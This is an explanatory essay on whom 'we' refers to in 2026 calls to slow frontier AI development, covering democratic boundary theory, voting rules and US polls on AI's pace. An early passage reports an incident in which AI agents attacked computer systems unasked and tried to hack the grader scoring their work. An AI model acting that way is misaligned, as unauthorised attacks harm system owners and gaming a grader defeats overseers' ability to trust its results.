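# Who is the "we" that decides how transformative AI is built?

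## What "we" refers to in statements about building advanced AI

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American company that builds some of the world's most capable AI systems, and he was arguing that the whole industry should slow down. Executives, researchers, economists and politicians often say that "we" should build advanced AI, slow its development or stop it. Whom they mean by "we" determines who would have to act and whether those people are able to.

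Amodei's sentence uses "we" twice. The "we" who improve the capabilities of AI models are the staff of a handful of companies. The "we" who must slow down may be the same people or a much larger group. The larger group is possible because the plan in the rest of the essay depends on outside evaluators and governments, and few people in those roles have ever improved an AI model. Amodei is either describing how a few companies ought to behave or asking much of the world to restrain those companies, including his own. The grammar allows both readings, and different passages of the essay support each.

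### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Whether a system qualifies depends on its effects on work, income and institutions, not on its design.

A *frontier company* is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time, so which companies count changes over time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open statement by employees of such companies, has signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from smaller firms such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence.

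*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the intended goals or values, which leaves open whose intentions count. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. One is a recent alignment failure he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack into the grader scoring their work. The other is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he thinks could outpace human understanding and control.

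*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and public decisions can keep up. Amodei says explicitly that he does not want to halt training or technical progress. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) explains that pacing differs from a pause because it means choosing a speed, faster when security and resilience look adequate and slower when they don't. He thinks no one yet knows what pacing would involve in practice, but he describes three candidates: limits on the computing power and other resources that go into AI development, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and a cap on how much progress anyone may make in a given time. Someone would have to set the limits, judge whether developers meet the standards or measure the progress, and these roles could fall to different people or institutions.

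*Legitimacy* is a body's right to decide for others, as distinct from its power to do so. A company that owns the computers and employs the engineers has the power to set its own pace, but that power and good motives are not enough to give it the right to set the pace for everyone affected, including people who have never heard of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

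### Four groups that "we" can name

Sometimes "we" means the *deciding group*, the people or bodies whose choice settles how AI development goes. Amodei often uses the word for a very small group of this kind. When he writes that "we have sought a middle way", he means Anthropic. Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes a line from the essay in which he again means Anthropic, this time about the company's reports on its own models: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This "we" can clearly act, since a company does choose what goes into its reports. Amodei's point is that outsiders should be able to check them.

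The *affected group* is everyone whose life the choice changes, whether or not they have a say. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* defines a similar group, "public stakeholders", as people and groups outside an AI firm who depend on its products, feel their effects or have an interest in their deployment. A chief executive could accept that definition and still give those people nothing to decide. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) goes much further, arguing that every person and community affected by AI systems is entitled to shape and govern them. A speaker who warns that AI will change "our" lives is referring to the affected group without taking a position on that entitlement.

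Careful drafters keep the people they call on to act separate from "we". In *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a declaration that The Elders issued on 27 March 2026, "we" are the signatories, a mix of AI leaders, Nobel prize winners and former presidents and prime ministers. They call on governments to act because governments "have the power to change it". The declaration refers separately to the people in whose interest governments should act, so it is clear who is asking whom to do what.

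The last and largest "we" is humanity as a whole. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We now, globally and collectively, need to activate a slow and rickety policy apparatus". Humanity as a whole has no such apparatus. Amodei wanted mandatory testing and auditing of frontier models, modeled on the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs, with power to block or reverse a release. Bodies with powers like those belong to particular states or groups of states, so anyone who tries to act on a statement about this "we" ends up making a proposal to a few legislatures.

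Speakers can move between these groups within a few words. Hours after the September essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a post that Aldo Grech (2026) quotes in *Dario Is Right*. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and, on the proposal to let independent evaluators into the companies, added that "we will do the same". The first "we" means at least the industry, and perhaps governments too, while the second means OpenAI. The company had distinguished the two groups more clearly that summer, when it endorsed the employees' statement. In the text that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI thought that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", while "we" hoped to contribute to the tools for doing so. Amodei writes that "we must slow" and then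 commits Anthropic alone to the first step of his plan. These are only three examples, but in each one a large group has a duty and a smaller group makes the promise, so readers who want to know what anybody has undertaken to do can look for the smaller group.

### Whom three texts of 2026 call on

On 13 July 2026 four economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, released a statement titled "We Must Act Now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it. The organisers counted sixteen Nobel laureates among them (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026), while Reuters reported fifteen (*Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact*, 2026). Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

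The statement, which is 88 words long according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*, uses "we" only in its title. The closest phrase in the body is "our economy", which the signatories say AI could transform on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and in far less time. They call on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to study the economics of transformative AI and to build the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer it in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society".

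The signatories are largely calling on themselves. Most are economists or AI researchers. The rest include technologists such as Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman, and people with policymaking experience, such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. But some of them used a wider "we" in comments that accompanied the release. Agrawal said that the outcome depends on "how we choose to re-architect our political and economic systems". No profession has the power to do that, so this "we" must mean whole countries. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the broad support to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague", which seems right. Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen could sign the same four sentences partly because they don't specify who would do the steering, or how.

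*Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July, according to Simon Willison (2026). It had 1,324 signatures when he wrote about it in early August and later reached 1,386. Here "we" are the employees who signed. They ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace of automated AI development deliberately. They want the means to slow down later if necessary, but do not ask for a slowdown now. They appeal to a government because each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

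In *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) drew attention to the senior executives among these employees. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. People who help set the pace of development at their companies were therefore asking a government for tools that could restrain it. That is consistent if they are right that no company can realistically be the first to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Another signatory, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, wrote as a foreign national who considers a US-supported effort vital to everyone's prosperity. His comment highlights the gap between those asked to act and those affected,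 because the request goes to one government and most people with a stake in the answer cannot vote for it.

In his essay, Amodei addresses different groups at different steps. He wants each frontier company to admit evaluators, and governments to require this of companies that do not volunteer. He wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, with government support where the law makes that difficult. He also wants the United States and other democratic governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He mentions the public when he explains what the extra time is for: "society must have a say in how this technology is used". A say in how people use AI is much less than a say in how fast companies build it, which is the subject of the essay, though Amodei does add that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. In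 November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). There he wrote that the risks depend on the choices of "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it", naming two groups where the September sentence had used one pronoun.

### Society as beneficiary or participant

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks the economists who signed "We Must Act Now" left open the question "Who is 'we'?" Landemore, who works at Yale and Oxford, is a leading designer of citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she agrees with everything in the statement but objects that it calls on three elite groups and mentions society only once, "as a beneficiary, not as a participant". She finds the same assumption in two widely discussed forecasts,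 "AI 2027" and "Europe 2031", that a small number of people will decide for everybody else, with nobody proposing to find out what the rest want.

As a reading of the text this is accurate. "Society" does occur once, as the object of the verb "benefits".

Addressing policymakers, however, doesn't imply that the public should have no say. A call to action has to go to someone who can act, and an appeal to all of humanity to build guardrails would reach no one in particular. When residents petition the council for a safer road crossing, nobody infers that pedestrians should have no voice in the matter. Policymakers in a democracy also represent the public and answer to voters. At least one signatory understood the statement this way. Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who wrote that "we must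 be intentional and make collective, democratic choices" and not leave the outcome to market forces. Landemore herself ends by appealing to Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg by name, and then to governments and the United Nations, because they have the reach and standing to run the worldwide consultation she proposes.

The reply refutes the idea that naming three groups excludes the others, but it is weaker against another part of Landemore's case. She asks the powerful to let other people into the decision, and the economists could have asked for that too in perhaps ten more words. They also chose the goal in advance. AI that "complements humans" sounds uncontroversial, but Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, thinks it requires turning away from the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which he regards as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work.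 Some of the public would welcome that change and some might prefer the cheaper goods, but the statement doesn't propose asking them.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objects from the other direction, doubting that anyone should steer AI. In a post quoted by Axios, he grants that AI may carry risks but objects to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". No self-appointed policymaker steered the steam engine, he wrote, and those who steered nuclear power destroyed it. Acemoglu's case for redirection implies that the industry's current focus already gives AI a direction. Much then depends on whether identifiable people choose AI's speed and direction, or whether these result from many separate choices that no one controls. *Pacing the Frontier* gives some support to each side. The employees behind it work for the companies that make the choices, but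 it also holds that the world today lacks the tools to pace the frontier as a whole. If so, the "we" who must slow down is not yet a body that could decide to do so.

### Questions to put to such a statement

A simple first test is to replace the pronoun with a name. "Anthropic must slow the pace at which Anthropic improves its models" is a proposal that one company could adopt tomorrow, whatever its rivals did. "Humanity must slow the pace at which a few companies improve their models" would need mechanisms that nobody has built. Other questions are easier to take up after the name is settled, since it is hard, for instance, to count views before knowing whose to include.

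1. Who should have a say? The candidates for Amodei's sentence run from the staff of one company to everyone alive.
2. What do those people want, and has anyone asked them?
3. They will disagree. By what procedure do their views become one decision?
4. Who can carry the decision out, with the legal authority, the staff and the control over computing power that it takes?
5. Will rivals hold to it when holding back costs them money or military advantage?
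6. Who gains and who loses, and is the speaker among the gainers?
7. Does technical work on the design of AI systems deal with any of this, or do researchers assume a single "we" whose goals the system is to serve?

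## Deciding who should have a say

Pacing could include limits on computing power. Suppose Congress considers a law that caps the size of *training runs*, the long computations that produce new AI models. The companies that build the strongest models are mostly American, so the law would affect what people in many countries can buy, what work they can find and what risks they run. Members of Congress would decide, and they answer to American voters. Should anyone else have a say?

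### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that how to decide who makes up "the people" was "a problem almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers" of democracy (quoted in Song 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*). In 1983 Frederick Whelan called it the *boundary problem* and argued that democratic theory cannot solve it.

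Whelan argues that before a group can vote on its own membership, someone has to decide who may take part in that vote. An earlier vote could settle this, but it would also need an electorate, and so would every vote before that. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) quotes his conclusion that a group's membership is "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically".

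The organisers of a referendum on whether Canadians and Kenyans should vote on the training cap would have to assume an answer when they chose who could take part. If they let only Americans vote, for example, they would be assuming that the matter is for Americans to decide. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the real example of the conflict in Northern Ireland. A unionist would have accepted a referendum across the United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist would have called those boundaries arbitrary, and both could have been sincere democrats.

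The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought every people should be left to decide who belongs to it. Dahl replied that, on this view, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and the American South was no less democratic for excluding Black southerners. If those conclusions are absurd, there must be some standard for membership that doesn't come from a vote. Arrhenius looks for one by distinguishing democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal. A voting method can't choose its own voters, but the ideal that justifies the method may also imply who should get to vote. Philosophers disagree about who that would be.

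### Citizens of the state where AI is built

The conventional answer is that American citizens should decide American law. Song defends this answer by arguing that democracy requires political equality, which means equal rights and a real chance to use them. It also requires solidarity, because people have to listen to one another, sometimes compromise, and pay for programmes that keep poorer citizens able to take part. Song argues that states secure these conditions and give voters accountable representatives, and that a worldwide electorate would be too large and unstable to do the same. This answer also has a practical advantage for the training cap, since the electorate already exists.

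Arrhenius uses nuclear fallout to test the view that only citizens should have a say. In his example, the US government can carry out an atmospheric nuclear test over Nevada, where the fallout will kill and injure Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind will carry it to Mexicans. Americans choose the border in a referendum. If only citizens count, nobody can call that vote undemocratic, even though the Mexicans it harms had no say. A dangerous AI system could also do harm across borders, so a vote against the cap could have the same defect.

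Robert Goodin argues in his chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022) that national electorates used to be easier to justify. Voting with one's neighbours made sense, he says, because neighbours had the most frequent and far-reaching dealings with each other. In his view, globalisation has made distance a poor guide to how much people affect one another.

Defenders of the national electorate can keep it but limit what it may do. *Defining the demos* argues that a people may govern itself provided that it doesn't harm outsiders, just as individuals may run their own lives provided that they don't injure others. This limit handles the bomb test well, but it is less help with AI, where the harm is a probability that experts dispute. Whoever decides whether a training run endangers foreigners would hold most of the power that the limit was meant to restrict,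 and someone would still have to decide who chooses that person.

### Everyone subject to the rules

Under the *all-subjected principle*, the people bound by a law should have a say in making it. Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, bases the best-known argument of this kind on personal autonomy. He argues that coercion subjects people to another's will. Even an enlightened autocrat could give them a good reason for it, so a democrat must also let them take part in deciding how the power is used. States use force and threats to keep foreigners out, so they owe foreigners a say in border policy.

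Abizadeh argues that the *demos*, the body of people entitled to rule, has no boundary in principle. The usual reply is that a people has a right to determine its own affairs, but he argues that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of who the "self" in self-determination is. He thinks separate states can still be legitimate, and even control their own borders, if the arguments for giving them that authority have been addressed to everyone through institutions in which outsiders also take part.

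A training cap would threaten penalties against anyone who trained a very large model in the United States, including citizens, other residents and foreign companies that rent American data centres. It would not threaten a Kenyan farmer with any penalty. Arrhenius similarly notes in a footnote that Swedish rules for the nuclear plants across the water from Copenhagen do not bind the Danes.

The all-subjected principle faces a worse difficulty when Congress rejects the cap. Congress then issues no new threat to anyone, and a company that trains a dangerous model isn't exercising state power, so people abroad would have no claim to a say in the outcome they might fear most. Abizadeh, writing about borders, says he doesn't reject the broader principle of including everyone affected but doesn't need it there. Deciding who should have a say over AI does seem to require it. Goodin and Arrhenius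 (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the all-subjected principle as sympathetically as they can and still conclude that the broader one must supplement it.

### Everyone affected

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, though its consequences troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should be allowed to vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl advised his readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd.

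Goodin pushed the principle further in 2007, in an argument that Song sets out. Giving votes to the people a decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on the result, and the result depends on who votes. If Congress passes the cap, for example, it may affect different people than if Congress rejects it. Goodin avoids this by including everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any question that could reach the ballot. On that reading, virtually everyone in the world should be able to vote on virtually everything.

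Goodin accepts this. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that his is the only coherent reading, but objects that people wanted the principle to set boundaries on who takes part in a decision, and it sets none if everybody is included in every decision. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, tries to restore some limits by including only those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. This should make many electorates smaller. To borrow an example from Arrhenius, Icelanders would have no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas.

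It would hardly reduce the electorate for the training cap, because the United States has the authority and capacity to limit training on its own territory, and effects abroad are easy to foresee if the models come anywhere near transformative AI. The different versions of the principle would give mostly the same electorate for AI, even where they give different ones for school curricula.

Whelan and Dahl both objected that each decision would need its own list of voters. Arrhenius replies that an ideal doesn't have to be usable as a procedure. We don't need a global referendum to see that a US law made without hearing from foreigners falls short of the ideal, and that one made after hearing from them comes closer.

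### Votes in proportion to stakes

If people's interests entitle them to vote, it isn't obvious that everyone should have the same number of votes. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) replace equality with this rule: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure by a theory of justice, so strong feelings alone wouldn't entitle anyone to extra votes.

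They regard equal voting as the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, as is plausibly true in a national election. On their account, a person with no stake gets no vote, and a matter that concerns only one person, such as what to believe, is for that person to decide. Individual rights and majority rule thus come from the same principle. They also argue that equal power can be disrespectful, because it lets people who are barely concerned overrule people who are deeply concerned.

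They add a short theorem. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that may give priority to people who are worse off. In a choice between a cap, x, and no cap, y, each person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, the size of the difference the choice makes to them. If everyone votes according to their interests, the cap wins when those who gain from it have more total weight than those who lose. That happens exactly when the sum of f(I) over the whole population is higher with the cap than without it. The vote therefore selects whichever option does more good in total, with as much extra weight for the worst-off as f contains. An equal vote doesn't guarantee this, because it counts the people on each side without considering how much each stands to gain or lose.

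Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if officials could measure stakes this well, a vote would still be needed to reveal which option serves each person better, because the weights record only how much the choice matters to that person. This works when people roughly agree on what is at stake, as they might about a new airport, but they don't agree about AI. Someone who expects AI to resemble the internet will see large stakes for some workers and investors and small ones for most people. Someone who thinks a runaway system could kill everyone will say that all stakes are enormous and about equal, so the proportional rule leads back to one person, one vote, with the whole world voting. To set the weights, officials would first have to decide which of these people is right, and much of the vote is about that same question.

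Song argues that proportional voting is politically difficult because it does little to shrink the electorate and can give foreigners more say than citizens. If a US trade decision affects the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of many US citizens, proportional voting would give the Latin Americans the greater say.

### Decision by the competent

Experts should influence decisions such as a cap on the size of training runs by giving reasons that voters come to accept. Few members of the public could say how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous, which is a reason to let experts set the cap. John Stuart Mill proposed a version of this in the nineteenth century, with extra votes for the educated, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey call his scheme unacceptable. An expert can judge whether a means will achieve a given end, but that knowledge doesn't give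 the expert a right to represent other people's interests, or make the expert understand those interests or want to advance them.

In a footnote they allow an exception: where all voters share the same interests and differ only in what they know, it may be acceptable to give the better informed more power. Parts of the AI question look like this. Nearly everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe, so whether a particular model can be contained is mainly a matter of fact. But people's interests diverge on how many years of medical progress or economic growth to give up for a smaller chance of catastrophe, and engineers have no special standing on that question. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for AI in public spaces, in which residents have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts work within those limits.

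Congress could then set the level of acceptable risk and leave the technical threshold to specialists. It would need to choose them carefully, since many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies the cap would restrain.

### The training cap under each rule

The following figures are invented. In a world of 200 people, 90 are US citizens, 10 live in the United States without citizenship and 100 live elsewhere. The cap would give 60 people, 30 of them US citizens and 30 abroad, time to retrain before AI takes over their work. They have a large stake in the cap and support it. The other 140 oppose it because they would wait a little longer for cheaper services, though their stake is only a fifth as large.

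| Rule | Who votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the state | 90 US citizens | 30 | 60 | Cap fails |
| Everyone subject to the rules | 100 US residents, citizens or not | 30 | 70 | Cap fails |
| Everyone affected, one vote each | All 200 people | 60 | 140 | Cap fails |
| Votes in proportion to stakes | All 200 people, with five votes for each large stake and one for each small one | 300 | 140 | Cap passes |
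| Decision by the competent | A panel of experts | – | – | Depends on who picks the panel |

Adding voters from abroad doesn't change the result here, because opinion there is divided in much the same way as in the United States. The weights change the result because the cap passes whenever a large stake counts more than two and a third times as much as a small one, and here it counts five times as much.

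Weighting can also favour speed. Suppose instead that the 60 are seriously ill and hope faster AI development will bring a treatment, while the other 140 would mildly prefer a slower pace. An equal vote of everyone affected would pass the cap by 140 to 60, but a weighted vote would defeat it by 300 to 140.

Abstention can have a similar effect without formal weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a high-stakes minority of 40 per cent opposed by a low-stakes majority of 60 per cent. If the whole minority votes and more than a third of the majority abstains, the minority wins even though every vote counts equally.

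### People who cannot vote now

Children will live longest with whatever Congress decides. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a voting age is defensible because most children become competent at similar ages, so a threshold stigmatises nobody. They also hold that people who can't represent themselves keep their share of power, and that suitable trustees should exercise it. On the main political issues, they would have the whole electorate represent children, rather than just their parents, because parents have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. In practice, this leaves adults with the votes they already have and an unenforceable duty to use some of their influence for others.

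They recommend the same arrangement for future people. Arrhenius, in a chapter of Bowman's collection, considers a bolder one, in which "guardian angels" vote in the interests of people not yet born. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Living voters might count for very little, because if humanity survives for long, future people could outnumber the present population many times over, and their guardians would win any vote when they agreed.

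Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, would give future people no votes. He argues that nobody alive today can affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out is consistent with the all-affected principle. A well-known argument for a similar claim is that large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so people in the distant future could not say that a different policy would have made *them* better off. But many philosophers think a policy can be wrong even if it leaves no particular person worse off. The dispute matters less for the cap for anyone who expects transformative AI within a decade or two, since most of the people in question have already been born.

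People in countries without frontier companies are alive, competent and able to say what they want, but they can't vote for Congress, and their own parliaments have no frontier company to regulate. Amodei's September 2026 plan reaches them, if at all, through what their governments can obtain from the governments of countries with such companies. This is a serious exclusion under the all-affected and proportional principles, but on Song's view it has to be accepted for democracies to work.

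Some proposals would let foreigners be heard without giving them a vote. Song reports a suggestion by the political theorist David Miller that people whom a foreign government is liable to coerce could send representatives to speak to its legislature before it decides. She replies that a hearing alone falls short of what the coercion principle demands. It would still be a good first step for AI, because Congress could invite such testimony on a training cap without amending the constitution, and legislators would at least know foreigners' views even if they disregarded them.

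Brighouse and Fleurbaey go much further and say that their principle "cries out for" some kind of world government. Goodin expects people who already have the vote to resist extending it to anyone else. He recalls that in nineteenth-century Britain the middle classes, once they could vote, lost interest in helping those who still could not.

### What kind of authority technology companies have

So far, mainly companies have made commitments in answer to the September call, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the Stockholm political scientists Erman and Furendal ask whether such companies can make up for the missing electorate. They distinguish three kinds of authority. *Epistemic authority* belongs to those whom others trust to judge what counts as knowledge, and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have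 it because their research informs regulation. *Market authority* comes from economic weight. *Moral authority* belongs to organisations whose mission is to promote widely accepted moral goals, such as many charities and campaign groups.

None of these makes an organisation a *democratic agent*, in their terms one that decides on behalf of others because those others have authorised it. Authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments appoint the European Commission. A private body can also acquire this status, as the International Committee of the Red Cross did when the Geneva Conventions gave it a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Nobody has given a technology company a similar mandate. Even a company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would not be a democratic agent, because those citizens would not have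 authorised it.

Companies can still be what Erman and Furendal call *agents of democracy*, which strengthen values such as transparency and accountability without a mandate to decide for anyone. Anthropic acts as one by promising to admit outside evaluators, provided the promise is more than an attempt to win customers' trust. Erman and Furendal are more hopeful about bodies with moral or epistemic authority, to which states may one day delegate power. If Congress gave independent evaluators a legal mandate to enforce the training cap, the evaluators would have a better claim than any company to act for the American public. They would have no better claim than Congress to act for Kenyans.

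### The case for and against democratising AI

Companies often use "democratising AI" to mean giving more people access to it. *Democratising AI* (2023) separates four meanings: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits and wider control over governance. It gives priority to governance, because people might decide democratically to restrict access, for example through a training cap.

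*Position*, the 2025 paper that proposes a "Right to AI", calls for control in the governance sense and gives four arguments for it. First, AI systems influence who gets loans and university places, so the people affected should have a say. Second, models trained on large datasets can miss the values of minorities, so minorities need a part in design. Third, a few organisations that control AI's output could narrow the range of views in a whole society. Fourth, the public produced much of the data, so it should share in owning and managing it. The paper also ranks arrangements on a four-step ladder. People are only consumers on the lowest step. The second step is company control with some user feedback, and the third is government control. On the highest step, citizens govern AI themselves through data trusts, cooperatives and assemblies.

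Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes this kind of broad and direct participation. He makes five objections:

1. The call for it rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a genuine demand for legitimacy.
2. It duplicates existing structures of government.
3. It takes so many resources that it creates injustices of its own.
4. It is morally short-sighted and brings new moral problems.
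5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

His alternative is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

*The urban right to AI* responds to concerns about cost by pointing out that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings. It argues that they should scale the expense to the risk and compare it with the cost of a harmful system. It concedes that organised interests can capture participatory bodies and that local deliberation can reproduce exclusion, and it proposes training for participants and explicit rules as a remedy.

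The evidence on duplication can support either side. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participation in US public-sector AI has become very good at documenting what communities say, but that this doesn't limit what agencies do. Supporters of a Right to AI can take this as proof that existing structures don't share power. Himmelreich can answer that participation was the remedy offered and that it changed little. He also gets support from *Power to the People?* (2022), which favours participation but grants that it is not the best mechanism for decisions that democratic institutions and laws should settle, especially where the state will use coercion.

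Other critics fear what a majority would do with control. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a conception of democracy that looks for the majority's true values and then pushes minorities to go along. The proportional principle partly answers this concern, since it leaves a choice that affects only one person to that person. Siddarth, in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, observes that advocates of participation tend to sacrifice progress for it, though she thinks a good system needs progress, participation and safety together. Slower progress is a weaker objection when the proposal is to slow down. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible-sounding misconceptions, but grant that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

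The two sides differ most over how democratic a law like the training cap would be. On the Right to AI ladder, it counts as government control, one step short of the goal. For Himmelreich, an accountable legislature passing such a law and a well-run agency enforcing it would already be much of what democratic control means. On this law, he seems to have the better case within the United States, because a neighbourhood council or data cooperative has no means of imposing a coercive, nationwide cap. But his alternative improves institutions that are accountable to Americans, so it does nothing for Dahl's friend in Latin America.

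## Finding out what people want

Whichever group has the best claim to a say over AI, somebody has to ask its members what they want. Pollsters have done this often in the United States. In the month after Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, at least four national polls asked about the speed of AI. In those four, between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents roughly agreed with him. The figures varied partly because the pollsters asked different questions.

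### Polls, interviews and forums

A *poll* puts one question, with a fixed set of answers, to a sample that should resemble a larger population. If the sample is chosen at random, it can be surprisingly small. For an answer that half the population would give, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of respondents. With 2,140 respondents, the margin is about 2.1 percentage points. Pollsters usually report a somewhat larger margin, because weighting the answers to match the population reduces precision. A poll can show how many people would pick an answer that somebody else wrote, but not whether they had thought about the question before.

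An *open interview* lets people answer in their own words and lets the interviewer follow up. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study of people who use the company's Claude chatbot, many began with productivity but talked about their lives outside work when the interviewer asked what they hoped to gain from it. One office worker in Colombia had cooked with their mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A poll with a fixed list of answers probably wouldn't have included that. The drawback of open interviews is that someone has to sort the replies into categories afterwards, and a small category only shows that few people raised a subject, though more people may care about it.

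A *deliberative forum* gives people information and time to argue before asking for their opinion. The best-known version is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin, now at Stanford, developed in the late 1980s. According to Democracy Technologies, the organisers poll a random, representative sample, invite the same people to discuss the issues, and then poll them again. The second poll is evidence of what the public might think if everyone had the same opportunity, rather than what it thinks now.

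The share of people who express fear of human extinction from AI depends heavily on how they are asked. In late September, 73 per cent of American adults told Quinnipiac University pollsters that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When Anthropic's interviewer asked Claude users whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what they valued, only 6.7 per cent brought up extinction or loss of control. The two groups differ, but most of the gap probably arises because Quinnipiac asked about the threat directly, while Claude users had to raise it themselves.

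### Five American polls on the speed of AI

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected the wording and results of five national polls. The pollsters' own publications add some detail:

- Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed registered voters, not all adults.
- AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, used a panel recruited by probability sampling, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.
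- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the pace of development along with trust, safety standards and human survival.
- The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) sums up the result as a wish to slow development "but not stop it".
- Fox News (2026) had a Democratic and a Republican firm direct its poll jointly, almost eight months before Amodei's essay.

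| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 74% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | – | 54% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% | – | – | – |
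| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 58% | 41% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 60% | 54% |

The margins of error range from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. AP-NORC counts independents who lean towards a party with that party. Quinnipiac published no party figures for this question.

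The most consistent result is that few people want AI to develop faster. Between 1 and 8 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too slowly or that companies should speed up.

### How the wording moves the figure

CBS News and Quinnipiac ran polls about a week apart asking what American AI companies should do, each with four answers ranging from stopping to speeding up. Quinnipiac found 22 points more support for stopping or slowing down than CBS News did. With samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap above about four points.

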